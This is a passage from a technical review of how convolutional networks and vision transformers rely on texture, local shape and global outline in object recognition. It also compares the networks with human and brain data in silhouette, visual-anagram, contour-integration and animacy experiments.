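They conclude that false edges alone do not explain the fall in accuracy, and the table supports them. But the borders alone caused about half of the drop for the basic ResNet50 and about two thirds for the modern version. Some of that drop may reflect reliance on shape, since the borders also interrupt real contours. For the two ResNets, the shuffle results probably overstate reliance on local shape substantially.

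Networks with modern training may also do well on shuffled pictures because they were trained on similar ones, and not because they rely less on local shape. CutMix, a common training method, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, which creates the same kind of straight false edge. In the training details that Burgert and colleagues compiled, the eight networks listed with CutMix kept at least 44% of their accuracy on the fine grid, and the four without it kept at most 42%. However, the training differed in many other ways, and the modern ResNet50 remained sensitive to added borders despite CutMix.

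The results also depend on the choice of photographs. Most of the 800 were pictures that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, and these probably contain several strong cues. Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, where it kept 62% of its accuracy after texture filtering and 24% after fine shuffling. On the selected pictures, the figures were 80% and 28%. Texture therefore mattered more on the full set, although some of the difference must come from having to separate similar categories such as dog breeds. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than filtering did in 88% of the categories. The categories that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall.

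Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits weaken cues without eliminating them, that filtering and shuffling add artefacts, and that some training methods resemble the test. They also note that brief viewing and 16 categories do not capture the full range of human vision. Kim and colleagues add that the method does not fully account for low-level texture cues. Kayyam points out that removing shape while keeping texture is harder than the reverse, so such a test is unlikely to isolate both cues equally well.

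Kim and colleagues also applied the method to three ResNet-50s whose training encouraged the use of shape, and these networks appeared to have shifted towards texture. The researchers count this result against the method. The result may also follow from how removal tests work. A network that has learned to recognise shape under difficult conditions may cope better when shape is damaged, and the test then records less reliance on shape.

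### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to put the two kinds of edit on one scale by measuring how much harder each makes it to tell the 16 categories apart. Their measure does not use the networks under test. It describes each picture by the strength of its detail at several scales and in several regions, then finds the combinations of those numbers that best separate the categories in the unaltered pictures. Let $z_i$ be the resulting description of picture $i$, $\mu_k$ the average description in category $k$, $n_k$ the number of pictures in that category and $\mu$ the average over all pictures. The separation between categories is

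$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

$J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an edit is $1 - J_{\text{altered}}/J_{\text{clean}}$, which is 0 if the categories remain as easy to separate as before.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits. To disrupt shape, they stretched and bent the picture smoothly, which avoids false edges. To disrupt texture, they used Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels even across edges. They varied the strength of both edits and compared accuracy at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet50, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

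The new edits may explain as much of the reversal as the matching does. Before any matching, at one representative setting, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. The ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion.

Blur also damages contours. Burgert and colleagues scored the same blur as preserving 0.35 of the texture and 0.66 of the shape, so part of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from local shape. Distortion bends an ear but leaves it whole and attached to the head, whereas a fine shuffle may cut it in two. The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both are consistent with convolutional networks depending heavily on fine local structure, and neither cleanly separates texture from small contours within that structure.

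The damage scale also has a weakness. Jiang and colleagues used up to 512 numbers per picture to separate only 800 pictures, and measured the clean separation on those same pictures, so some of the separation is probably accidental and almost any edit would destroy that part. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the edits, networks, pictures and features they used.

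Vision transformers did better on average in this study as well. At the representative settings, five of them kept about 84% of their accuracy under each edit, while the convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under distortion.

### Keeping only one cue

Removing two cues at once makes it harder for a network to compensate for a missing cue. When Burgert and colleagues did this to natural photographs, a ResNet50 did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. However, some cues were still removed more fully than others. The "shape only" pictures probably kept about half of their texture, while the "texture only" pictures lost most of their shape and gained false edges.

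In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), Ge, Xiao and colleagues instead made a separate picture for each cue. They first cut the object out of its background. For shape, they kept its outline and an estimate of how far each part was from the camera. For texture, they joined four greyscale patches from inside the object. For colour, they scrambled the picture to destroy its shapes but preserve its overall colours. They trained a small ResNet on each kind of picture, then trained a final classifier on the activations of all three.

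They tested this system on three sets of ImageNet categories, which they chose because they expected people to recognise them mainly by shape, texture or colour. They also showed the single-cue pictures to 109 people. The table gives the networks' accuracy, with people's accuracy in brackets.

| Expected main cue | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only | All three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
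| Shape | 90% (90%) | 84% (49%) | 71% (17%) | 95% |
| Texture | 64% (33%) | 81% (40%) | 65% (11%) | 91% |
| Colour | 70% (32%) | 73% (20%) | 82% (47%) | 92% |

The networks and the people both did best with the expected cue in every set, though the choice of categories made this likely. The networks' results with the other cues are more informative. Even in the set chosen for shape, a network identified 84% of the pictures from texture alone, so the cues in photographs evidently overlap a great deal. People did much worse with the weaker cues, but they had only two reference pictures per category, while each network had trained on many pictures of the same kind.

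Ge and colleagues then estimated how much each cue contributed to the combined system's answers. If $V_s$ is the list of activations from the shape network and $p_k$ is the output for category $k$, the contribution of shape is

$$S_s^k = \max\left(0, \sum_j \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial V_{s,j}} V_{s,j}\right)$$

Each term multiplies an activation by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. Averaged over pictures, shape made up 47% of the three contributions in the set chosen for shape but only 5% in the set chosen for texture. Yet shape alone correctly identified 64% of the pictures in the texture set. The combined system made little use of a fairly informative cue when a better one was available.

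The shares also varied with the task. In a collection of bird photographs, colour contributed 58% and the other two cues 21% each, which is plausible because birds have similar shapes and all have feathers. In a collection of vehicles, shape contributed most for boats (40%) and colour contributed most for military vehicles (52%). These figures come from a system built to compute the three cues separately. They can show which cues help classify the images in a dataset, but an ordinary network trained on the same dataset may use a different mixture.

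### A network that sees only small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) limited the size of the image patches a network could use, instead of the type of cue. They built their network, BagNet, by replacing most of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. Each position in the last layer then receives information from a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide.

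BagNet turns each patch $x_p$ into a list of 2,048 features, $f(x_p)$, and computes a score for every label from them. The score for label $c$ on the whole picture is the average over its $P$ patches:

$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $w_c$ is a list of learned weights. The formula does not include where a patch is or which patches are next to it. Brendel and Bethge observe that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

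With 33-pixel patches, BagNet's five highest-scoring labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. These results were surprising in 2019 because earlier systems that counted local features had reached about 75%. When only the top label counts, Kim and colleagues report 64% accuracy for the 33-pixel BagNet and 76% for ResNet-50, which reaches about 80% with modern training.

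BagNet scores each patch separately, so researchers can see which parts of a picture produced an answer. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in these photographs tend to hold up their catch. It recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering, and relying on lettering led to mistakes with T-shirts and websites. BagNet's success shows that a system can label most ImageNet pictures correctly without any information about global shape, so high accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence that a network uses global shape. It does not show that texture alone is enough, because a beak or a finger is a local shape.

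Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks work like BagNet. The label scores of VGG-16 correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet, and both networks did poorly on similar categories. The researchers also used BagNet's scores to choose 100 small squares, about an eighth of the picture, and covered them. VGG-16's average probability for its leading label fell to between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on which BagNet's scores were used. For the much deeper ResNet-152, it fell only to between 0.37 and 0.39. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 evidently rely on many of the same regions as BagNet, but covering a cat's eyes also damages the arrangement of its face, so this test cannot show that they treat each region separately.

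Brendel and Bethge covered several separated patches of an image one at a time and added up the resulting changes in the network's score, then measured the change from covering all the patches at once. If a network adds up local evidence, the sum should match the change from covering them together. For VGG-16, the two matched closely when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. They matched less well for deeper and more accurate networks, which evidently combine information across larger distances. VGG-16 is therefore a much better candidate for a BagNet-like strategy than ResNet-152 is.

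Networks with similar accuracy again used cues differently. Kim and colleagues found that the 17-pixel BagNet labelled 59% of ImageNet pictures correctly and AlexNet 57%. But on pictures containing only contours, AlexNet's shape sensitivity was 0.36 and the BagNet's was 0.10. The 33-pixel BagNet's sensitivity was 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, whereas ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to both.

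BagNet also helps to interpret the shuffling experiment. Shuffling can hurt even a network that ignores arrangement, because it breaks up patches that cross tile borders. When a 224-pixel picture is cut into a 6×6 grid, only about 3% of 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one tile, compared with about 44% for a 3×3 grid. A BagNet would therefore probably do badly on the fine grid and much better on the coarse one, as the basic ResNet50 did. The ResNet50's fall to 28% is evidence that it needs intact structures a few dozen pixels wide, but little evidence that it uses the outline of the whole object.

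## Silhouettes, scrambled parts and the whole outline

A network's output may depend on intact parts, such as ears and wheel rims, but not on how those parts are arranged. Researchers test this by rearranging an object's parts while keeping their small contours, or by changing the small contours while keeping the overall outline.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape. The networks accounted for people's shape judgements on several image sets where earlier models had mostly failed. They also recognised about 40% of objects from black silhouettes, which have no colour, texture or internal lines. But silhouettes keep both local contours, such as ears, and the whole outline, so the networks could have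 used either.

### Early tests on silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave 40 black silhouettes to AlexNet and VGG-19. The right label was among VGG-19's five most probable for 20 of them, and among AlexNet's for 15. The mistakes suggested that the networks were responding to fragments of the outline. One bear silhouette had mostly straight edges, which are common on warplanes but rare on real bears. VGG-19's leading guesses for it included "warplane" and "studio couch", whereas people still see a bear because the overall outline is right.

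The researchers then took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and altered them in two ways, which *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* later described.

| Alteration | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged, many local edges kept | Accuracy fell to 28% | Same labels as before |
| Local contour changed, overall shape kept | No difficulty | Accurate classification disappeared |

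Each alteration worsened the performance of either people or networks, but not both. This suggests that the two rely on different properties of a silhouette, since an alteration that simply made the pictures harder should have affected both.

The experiment cannot support Baker and colleagues' conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape. It tested two early networks on a small number of pictures, and a label that stays the same after the parts are scrambled shows only that the fragments were sufficient. A network might still use their arrangement when the fragments fit more than one label.

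In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder ran a more controlled version of the test with animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. The animal kept nearly all of its local contour, but its legs no longer matched its head and back. People became worse at naming the animals, while the convolutional networks did about as well as before. Changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not help. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes very little, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Both experiments also predate several of the networks that now do best on this kind of test.

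### One set of tiles, two animals

Doshi and colleagues used *visual anagrams*, pictures whose parts depict one thing in one arrangement and something else in another, so that the correct answer changes while the parts stay exactly the same. In the version for networks, 16 square tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) uses related pictures to study how people perceive animacy.

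A diffusion model, which creates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, produced the tiles. At each step, such a model estimates the noise in the current picture $z$, given a description of what the picture should show. Doshi and colleagues obtained two estimates at every step, one for each animal, and combined them:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi(z))\big)$$

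Here $\Pi$ rearranges the 16 tiles and $\Pi^{-1}$ puts them back. The first term pulls the picture towards a wolf. The second rearranges the tiles, pulls the result towards an elephant, and returns the correction to the original order. After many steps, the same tiles match both descriptions. The descriptions specified a painting in simple black paint on a grey background, so that all the animals would have a similar surface.

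The set has 72 pairs of pictures and nine categories of animal, such as bear, frog, lizard and turtle. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. The *configural shape score* is the share of pairs for which it does so:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their correct labels, and $f$ is the network. The bracketed expression is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score about 1.2%. A network that relied only on which tiles were present would score 0, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same label when their correct labels differ. Unlike shape bias, this score cannot rise just because a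 network gets worse at recognising texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Some of the results were:

| Network | What it learned from | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 56 | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with text | 56 | 78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 44 | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 17 | 24% |
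| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | 12 | 17% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled pictures | 4 | 6% |

The first four are vision transformers, and the best networks came close to the human score. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 75% and 76%, but their configural shape scores differ by 54 points. With only 72 pairs, sampling error could explain a difference of a few points between two networks, but not one this large.

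The source of the top networks' advantage is less clear. Doshi and colleagues credit training objectives that require a consistent representation of the whole picture. However, these networks also trained on much more data. DINOv2 trained on 142 million pictures, about ten times as many as in the larger version of ImageNet, so the effects of the training objective and the amount of data are hard to separate.

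Requiring both answers to be right also exaggerates the differences between networks. If a network named each picture correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other picture in the pair, its score would be $p^2$. ViT-B/16's 24% would then correspond to about 49% accuracy on single pictures, and SigLIP's 78% to about 88%. A low score could come from general trouble with black paintings of animals or from attention to the tiles. Distinguishing these causes requires examining the kind of error or the activations.

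Still, the score correlates more strongly than shape bias with several other abilities. Its correlation with robustness to visual noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with a tendency to classify by the object rather than its background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

### Could the joins between tiles give the answer away?

Rearranging tiles creates new local patterns where they meet. Half an ear on one tile may join half an ear on the next, and a network could recognise the completed ear without using the arrangement of the whole animal.

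The BagNets' small patches can cross a join but can't cover much more. Despite their success on ImageNet, the three versions got only one, two and four of the 72 anagram pairs right. They should have done much better if small details at the joins were enough.

This rules out an explanation based on joins for features up to about 33 pixels wide. The tiles are roughly 60 pixels wide, so the check does not cover a network that recognises a complete head spread across two or three tiles. Such a network would use larger structures than a BagNet can, but not necessarily the whole outline. A control with patches of 60 or 100 pixels would show how much the high scores depend on structures of intermediate size.

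### How distant patches affect the answer

Patches in a vision transformer exchange information through a mechanism called attention, which researchers can restrict while the network is running. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16×16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch receive information only from patches within one or two steps of it, counting horizontally and vertically. In the opposite condition, they blocked those neighbours and allowed only more distant patches. The CLS token could always exchange information with every patch.

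Restricting the exchange of information to near neighbours sharply changed the CLS token and lowered the configural shape score, with the greatest effect in the middle layers. Blocking near neighbours had little or no effect. Losing distant information had less effect in ViT-B/16, which has a low score. These results come from an intervention, so they are evidence about what the output depends on.

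The first condition removes far more sources of information than the second, though. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of any patch, including the patch itself, so the first condition removes at least 243 sources and the second removes at most 13. But the amount of information removed can't by itself explain why the same restriction did much less harm in early and late layers than in the middle.

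"Distant" patches can be fairly close together in this experiment. A tile is at least four patches wide, so a patch three steps away may belong to the same tile. The results show that DINOv2 needs to combine information across more than two patches, but not how far across the animal it needs to do so.

A second analysis also works for convolutional networks, which have no attention to restrict. Doshi and colleagues compared the activations for three kinds of picture pair:

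- the same tiles forming different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant
- different tiles forming different animals
- different tiles forming the same animal, such as two wolves

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same tiles produced the most similar activations. Just past the middle of the network, the category began to affect similarity. By the final layers, shared tiles had no effect, and two wolves made of different tiles produced more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made of the same ones. In ResNet-50, shared tiles increased similarity more than a shared category did, even in the last layers.

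Across all the networks, those with higher configural shape scores tended to show less influence from shared tiles in the last layer (a correlation of −0.70) and more influence from a shared category (0.80). The category correlation is not very surprising, since a network can hardly name both animals correctly unless it represents the categories differently. The tile correlation is more informative because it suggests that ResNet-50's low score reflects continued sensitivity to the tiles and not just random confusion about unusual paintings.

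A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), tracked information about position separately from information about content. In high-scoring networks, the spatial relations among patches remained intact into deeper layers, while each patch's content came to reflect its wider surroundings. Removing the influence of those surroundings in the middle layers made the score collapse. The finding about position comes from tracking activations across layers, so it is weaker evidence that the output depends on position.

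### Outlines in larger groups of networks

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training. Their study appeared in *iScience* in September 2026, and the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz described the test in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to produce black silhouettes, patches of texture such as fur without a visible contour, and pictures filled with many small objects, which kept the objects' internal details but removed the usual large outline.

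None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. The researchers tested only this group of networks, so the finding should not be extended to other models, including newer vision-language models. The pictures filled with small objects are also ambiguous, because a small object that is complete has its own outline and can be recognised by more than its texture.

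*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports results for five leading networks. When the external contour was the only cue to shape and the texture came from a different object, the networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people named the shape in 87% and the texture in 56%. The tasks differed because the researchers told people which cue to name but gave the networks no such instruction. Even so, the networks' correct answers for both cues add up to 62%, which is below the people's 87% for shape alone. These networks slightly preferred shape to texture but were much worse than people at recognising shape.

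### Outlines made of fragments

People can recognise a frying pan from a few separated dashes along its contour. To do this, they must combine fragments that each reveal little, an ability psychologists call *contour integration*. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks.

The experiment used objects from 12 categories, including bananas, shovels and sewing machines, and replaced each object's contours with small separate elements. Half of the participants saw short line segments that followed the contour's direction, and the other half saw dots, which have no direction. The number of elements ranged from 12% to 100% of what would fit along the contours without overlapping. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of the 12 categories.

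The researchers obtained answers from the networks in two ways. If a network already produced ImageNet labels, they translated those labels into the 12 categories. They also trained a new linear classifier on each network's second-to-last layer, using 120 other fragmented pictures. The curves that they fitted to the results give these approximate accuracies, where guessing would give 8%:

| Elements shown | People | Networks, original labels | Networks, new classifier |
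|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

People benefited much more from extra fragments than the networks did on average, but individual networks differed widely. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of the same size, saying that all the networks fell far below human levels on fragmented pictures. The results in the earlier paper are less uniform. Averaged over all conditions, including intact photographs, the best network with a new classifier reached 55%, compared with 59% for the average person. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that was not among the 1,038 networks, came close to human accuracy without any extra training.

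Accuracy correlated strongly (0.81) with the number of pictures in a network's training set. Architecture mattered much less. Among networks trained only on the standard ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are hard to reconcile with Kayyam's view that architecture is the main obstacle, at least for this ability.

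Lonnqvist and colleagues compared line segments with dots to get better evidence of whether networks join the fragments together, since a network could recognise more of the pictures without doing so. Segments show the direction of the contour, which should help a viewer who is connecting them. People did better with segments, and so did many networks. The advantage tended to be larger in networks trained on more pictures, with a correlation of 0.59.

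Herzog and colleagues say contour integration in networks seems independent of their overall ability to recognise objects, but in the 2025 paper, the advantage for segments correlated at 0.67 with ImageNet accuracy across 50 selected networks. Both accounts could be partly right, since larger training sets tend to improve many abilities at once, but the summary doesn't provide enough support for the independence claim.

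### Unfamiliar pictures or a missing ability

The photographs used to train networks seldom include black silhouettes or objects made of dots, whereas people have seen drawings, shadows and partly hidden objects all their lives. A network might therefore fail these tests because the pictures are unfamiliar, even if it uses outlines to classify ordinary photographs. Baker and colleagues called a version of this difficulty the "latency problem": a network may contain information about shape that is overshadowed by other cues.

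Some of Baker and colleagues' own results support the objection. When they changed the black silhouettes to white on a black background, the number with a correct label among the network's top five fell from 20 to 7. Red silhouettes on white gave 9. The outlines were identical, so the extra failures must have come from the colours. For example, the network recognised a black cannon but gave "fire engine" as one of its leading answers for a red one. With thin outline drawings, neither network's first choice was ever correct, and VGG-19 had "envelope" as its first or second choice for 14 of the 40. Baker and colleagues suggest that white pictures with thin black lines resemble photographs of envelopes. A score on such drawings is a poor measure of whether the network can use an outline.

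Colour does not always have this effect. When Lonnqvist and colleagues put some of their fragmented objects on a red background instead of a black one, accuracy did not change significantly for a small group of networks. Their new classifiers provide stronger support for the objection. With all the fragments visible, accuracy was about 44% with a new classifier and 15% with the original labels. The networks' activations evidently contained useful information that their usual outputs did not reflect. Even with a classifier trained on the right kind of picture, however, the average network was still far less accurate than people. More training pictures might have narrowed the gap, since each classifier had only ten per category.

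Lonnqvist and colleagues trained entire ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs and fragmented copies of them. The networks became better at recognising fragmented objects, and did better with segments than with dots by a wider margin. They also had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on images with randomised textures, but became slightly worse at recognising full-colour pictures. A small convolutional network can evidently learn much of what this task requires, so its original failure does not show a fixed limit of the architecture.

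But training on intact contour pictures had little or no effect on the fragment test. The networks needed practice with fragments, which suggests that ordinary training had not taught them a necessary skill, and that they were not just unfamiliar with line drawings.

A network that learns the task may also not have learned to integrate contours in general. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a test in which a viewer must decide whether a set of lines contains a closed contour. According to Lonnqvist and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with additional training did well on pictures like those it was trained on, but generalised very poorly to others. They also cite a 2018 study in which ordinary convolutional networks struggled to learn to connect line segments across a picture, while a network with recurrent sideways connections succeeded.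 The ResNet-18 result shows that such connections are not necessary for recognising fragmented objects, but not whether the network would cope with a different style of fragment.

The success of the largest models fits both interpretations. A training set of several billion pictures includes more objects and viewpoints, but it probably also includes more sketches, logos and silhouettes. Lonnqvist and colleagues made their own test pictures and did not publish them until they had tested the networks, but they acknowledge that some networks may have trained on similar images.

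Unfamiliarity is a much weaker explanation for the experiments with rearranged parts. In the 2018 study, the networks classified the intact silhouettes correctly and gave the same labels after the researchers scrambled the parts. An unfamiliar style can explain why a network fails to recognise a bear, but not why it still recognises one after the outline is gone. The similarity analysis of the anagrams avoids the problem because all its pictures have the same painted style. For ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles were more alike than two wolves made from different tiles.

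## Images that share a shape but differ in category

A cow and a cow-shaped mug can have the same outline, so shape is the surface cue when testing whether an output depends on a category such as "animate". Researchers have tried to hold shape constant by using objects made to look like animals, matching animals with objects of similar shape, and making pictures that show something else when rotated. Much of this work tested people or monkeys, so it provides more guidance on designing such tests than evidence about networks.

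### A mug shaped like a cow

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, used 27 images in nine sets of three. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike that combined the two. One set was a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another was a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. The lookalike has the animal's eyes, limbs or wings but the ordinary object's function and size.

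The researchers tested people, their brains and two convolutional networks on the same images. The participants arranged the pictures on a screen by similarity, deciding for themselves what counted as similar. They also viewed the pictures in an MRI scanner, which measured activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. For the networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, the researchers took the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels and computed how different each pair of images was:

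$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(a_i, a_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of scores for image $i$, and $r$ is the correlation between two lists. The researchers then compared the results for all 351 image pairs with two idealised patterns. In the animacy pattern, the cow mug resembles the mug and differs from the cow, while the appearance pattern has the reverse.

People's arrangements correlated at 0.66 with the animacy pattern and 0.41 with the appearance pattern. The corresponding correlations were 0.73 and −0.04 for VGG-19, and 0.55 and −0.01 for GoogLeNet. In the same people, activity in the brain region, a major part of the visual system, matched appearance better than animacy, even while they were answering whether each picture showed a living animal. However, the front part of the region separated lookalikes from real animals to some extent.

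The images allow simpler explanations than the networks representing animacy. A cow mug shares a handle and a glazed surface with an ordinary mug. Even when comparing only pixels, Bracci and colleagues found that lookalikes resembled their matching objects more than other objects, but found no such match to their animals. A network that detects a handle and gives "coffee mug" a high score will group the cow mug with objects, whether or not it represents animacy. The primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, followed neither pattern, so the crudest differences between images probably aren't the whole explanation, but features such as handles and glaze could still be.

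The cow shape may have had little effect on the networks' outputs only because the networks rely more on texture. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, using 99 images, 33 of each kind, and several versions of AlexNet. The table gives each network's correlation with the two patterns.

| Network | Lookalikes grouped with objects | Lookalikes grouped with animals |
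|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary ImageNet training | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, images with randomised textures | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet with feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet, further training on animals and objects without lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet, further training with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| CLIP's image encoder | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Training AlexNet on randomised textures raised its shape bias to about 75% but hardly changed how it grouped the lookalikes, so a preference for texture is not the main reason for the grouping. However, a local shape such as a handle would still be useful to the network after this training.

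CLIP placed lookalikes about midway between animals and objects. A captioning system built on CLIP described the cow mug as "a coffee cup with a cow on it" and mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the original nine lookalikes. CLIP's results might be an effect of learning from text, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Duyck and colleagues used label scores for AlexNet and an internal layer for CLIP. In the earlier study, the two convolutional networks also showed some grouping by appearance (correlations of about 0.2) shortly before their final layers, but not in their label scores.

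The network clearly grouped images by appearance only when it was trained with lookalikes labelled as animals, and this grouping extended to lookalikes it had not seen. This training also made the network's pattern more like the one in the front part of the human brain region, raising the correlation from 0.08 to 0.18. A network can apparently learn either grouping from suitable labels. A cow mug is both a mug and a likeness of a cow, so neither grouping by itself shows that a network has learned a concept.

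### Snakes and ropes

A coiled snake and a coiled rope have much the same shape, though the rope wasn't made to imitate the snake. Pairs like this avoid some of the problems with lookalikes, because the rope has no eyes or scales. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, measured brain activity in people viewing animals and objects closely matched for shape and simple visual features. Some regions still responded more to one category than to the other. He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, also found strong category responses in the brains of people viewing round and elongated animals and tools with similar coarse image statistics.

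Proklova (2017), in *Disentangling the representations of object shape and object category in the brain*, used a shape-matched set with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Proklova concluded that this method was less sensitive to category information independent of shape. A study that fails to find such information may therefore have missed it because of the measurement method.

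Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) ran the equivalent test on networks in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used two sets of greyscale pictures rather than strict pairs, and within each set every category contained the same range of shapes. One set had 32 pictures of animals and other things, half of them long (such as a slug and a wooden spoon) and half compact. The other had 54 pictures, one for each combination of six categories (such as animals, tools and musical instruments) and nine shapes. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on a coarse description of each picture's layout. It predicted shape well, but it predicted category less accurately than chance in both sets.

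People rated how similar the pictures were in shape and, separately, in category. The researchers compared these ratings with the activations in each layer of four convolutional networks. Category was barely detectable in most layers and was strongest in the last. For the set of 54 pictures, the last layers' correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.37 with category and from 0.28 to 0.36 with shape. So the layers that represented category most strongly still represented shape.

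Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks represent category independently of low-level shape. Their evidence supports that fairly narrow claim, but an animal and a spoon with the same outline still differ in surface textures such as fur, skin or wood grain, and a description of coarse layout would miss most of this difference. Any network that can tell ImageNet's labels apart should also show the rise in the last layer, because that layer computes the label scores, and two animals could get similar scores just because both have fur.

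Some experiments support this objection. *Texforms* are distorted pictures that keep an object's local texture and coarse form but lose the clear contours that make it recognisable. According to *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, texforms of animals and objects evoke the same large-scale division in the human visual system as recognisable pictures do. Some brain responses also seem to rank animals by how animate they are, but *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* attributes this ranking to how much each animal looks like a human face or body. Matching outlines therefore still leaves several other surface cues that vary with category.

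### The same pixels, rotated

Boger and Firestone removed nearly all of these remaining differences by using one picture for both categories. They used a diffusion model to generate several thousand candidate images that seem to change category when rotated, and chose six, including a dog that becomes a boot, an elephant that becomes a sofa and a rabbit that becomes a pair of shoes. Texture, contrast and contours are the same in both orientations because the pixels are the same. The images stay intact, unlike the tile pictures that Doshi and colleagues gave to networks. Boger and Firestone tested only people.

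In the memory experiments, participants saw five objects for one second. Three seconds later the objects reappeared with one replaced, and participants had to find the change. They were more accurate when an animate object replaced an inanimate one or the reverse, by 3.7 percentage points in one experiment and 4.7 in another. A change from a rabbit to a boot was easier to notice than a change from a rabbit to a dog, even though the boot and the dog were the same picture.

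In the search experiments, participants looked for a target among other objects, without instructions to attend to animacy. They found an animal among inanimate objects, or an inanimate object among animals, about 80 to 120 milliseconds faster than a target surrounded by objects from its own category.

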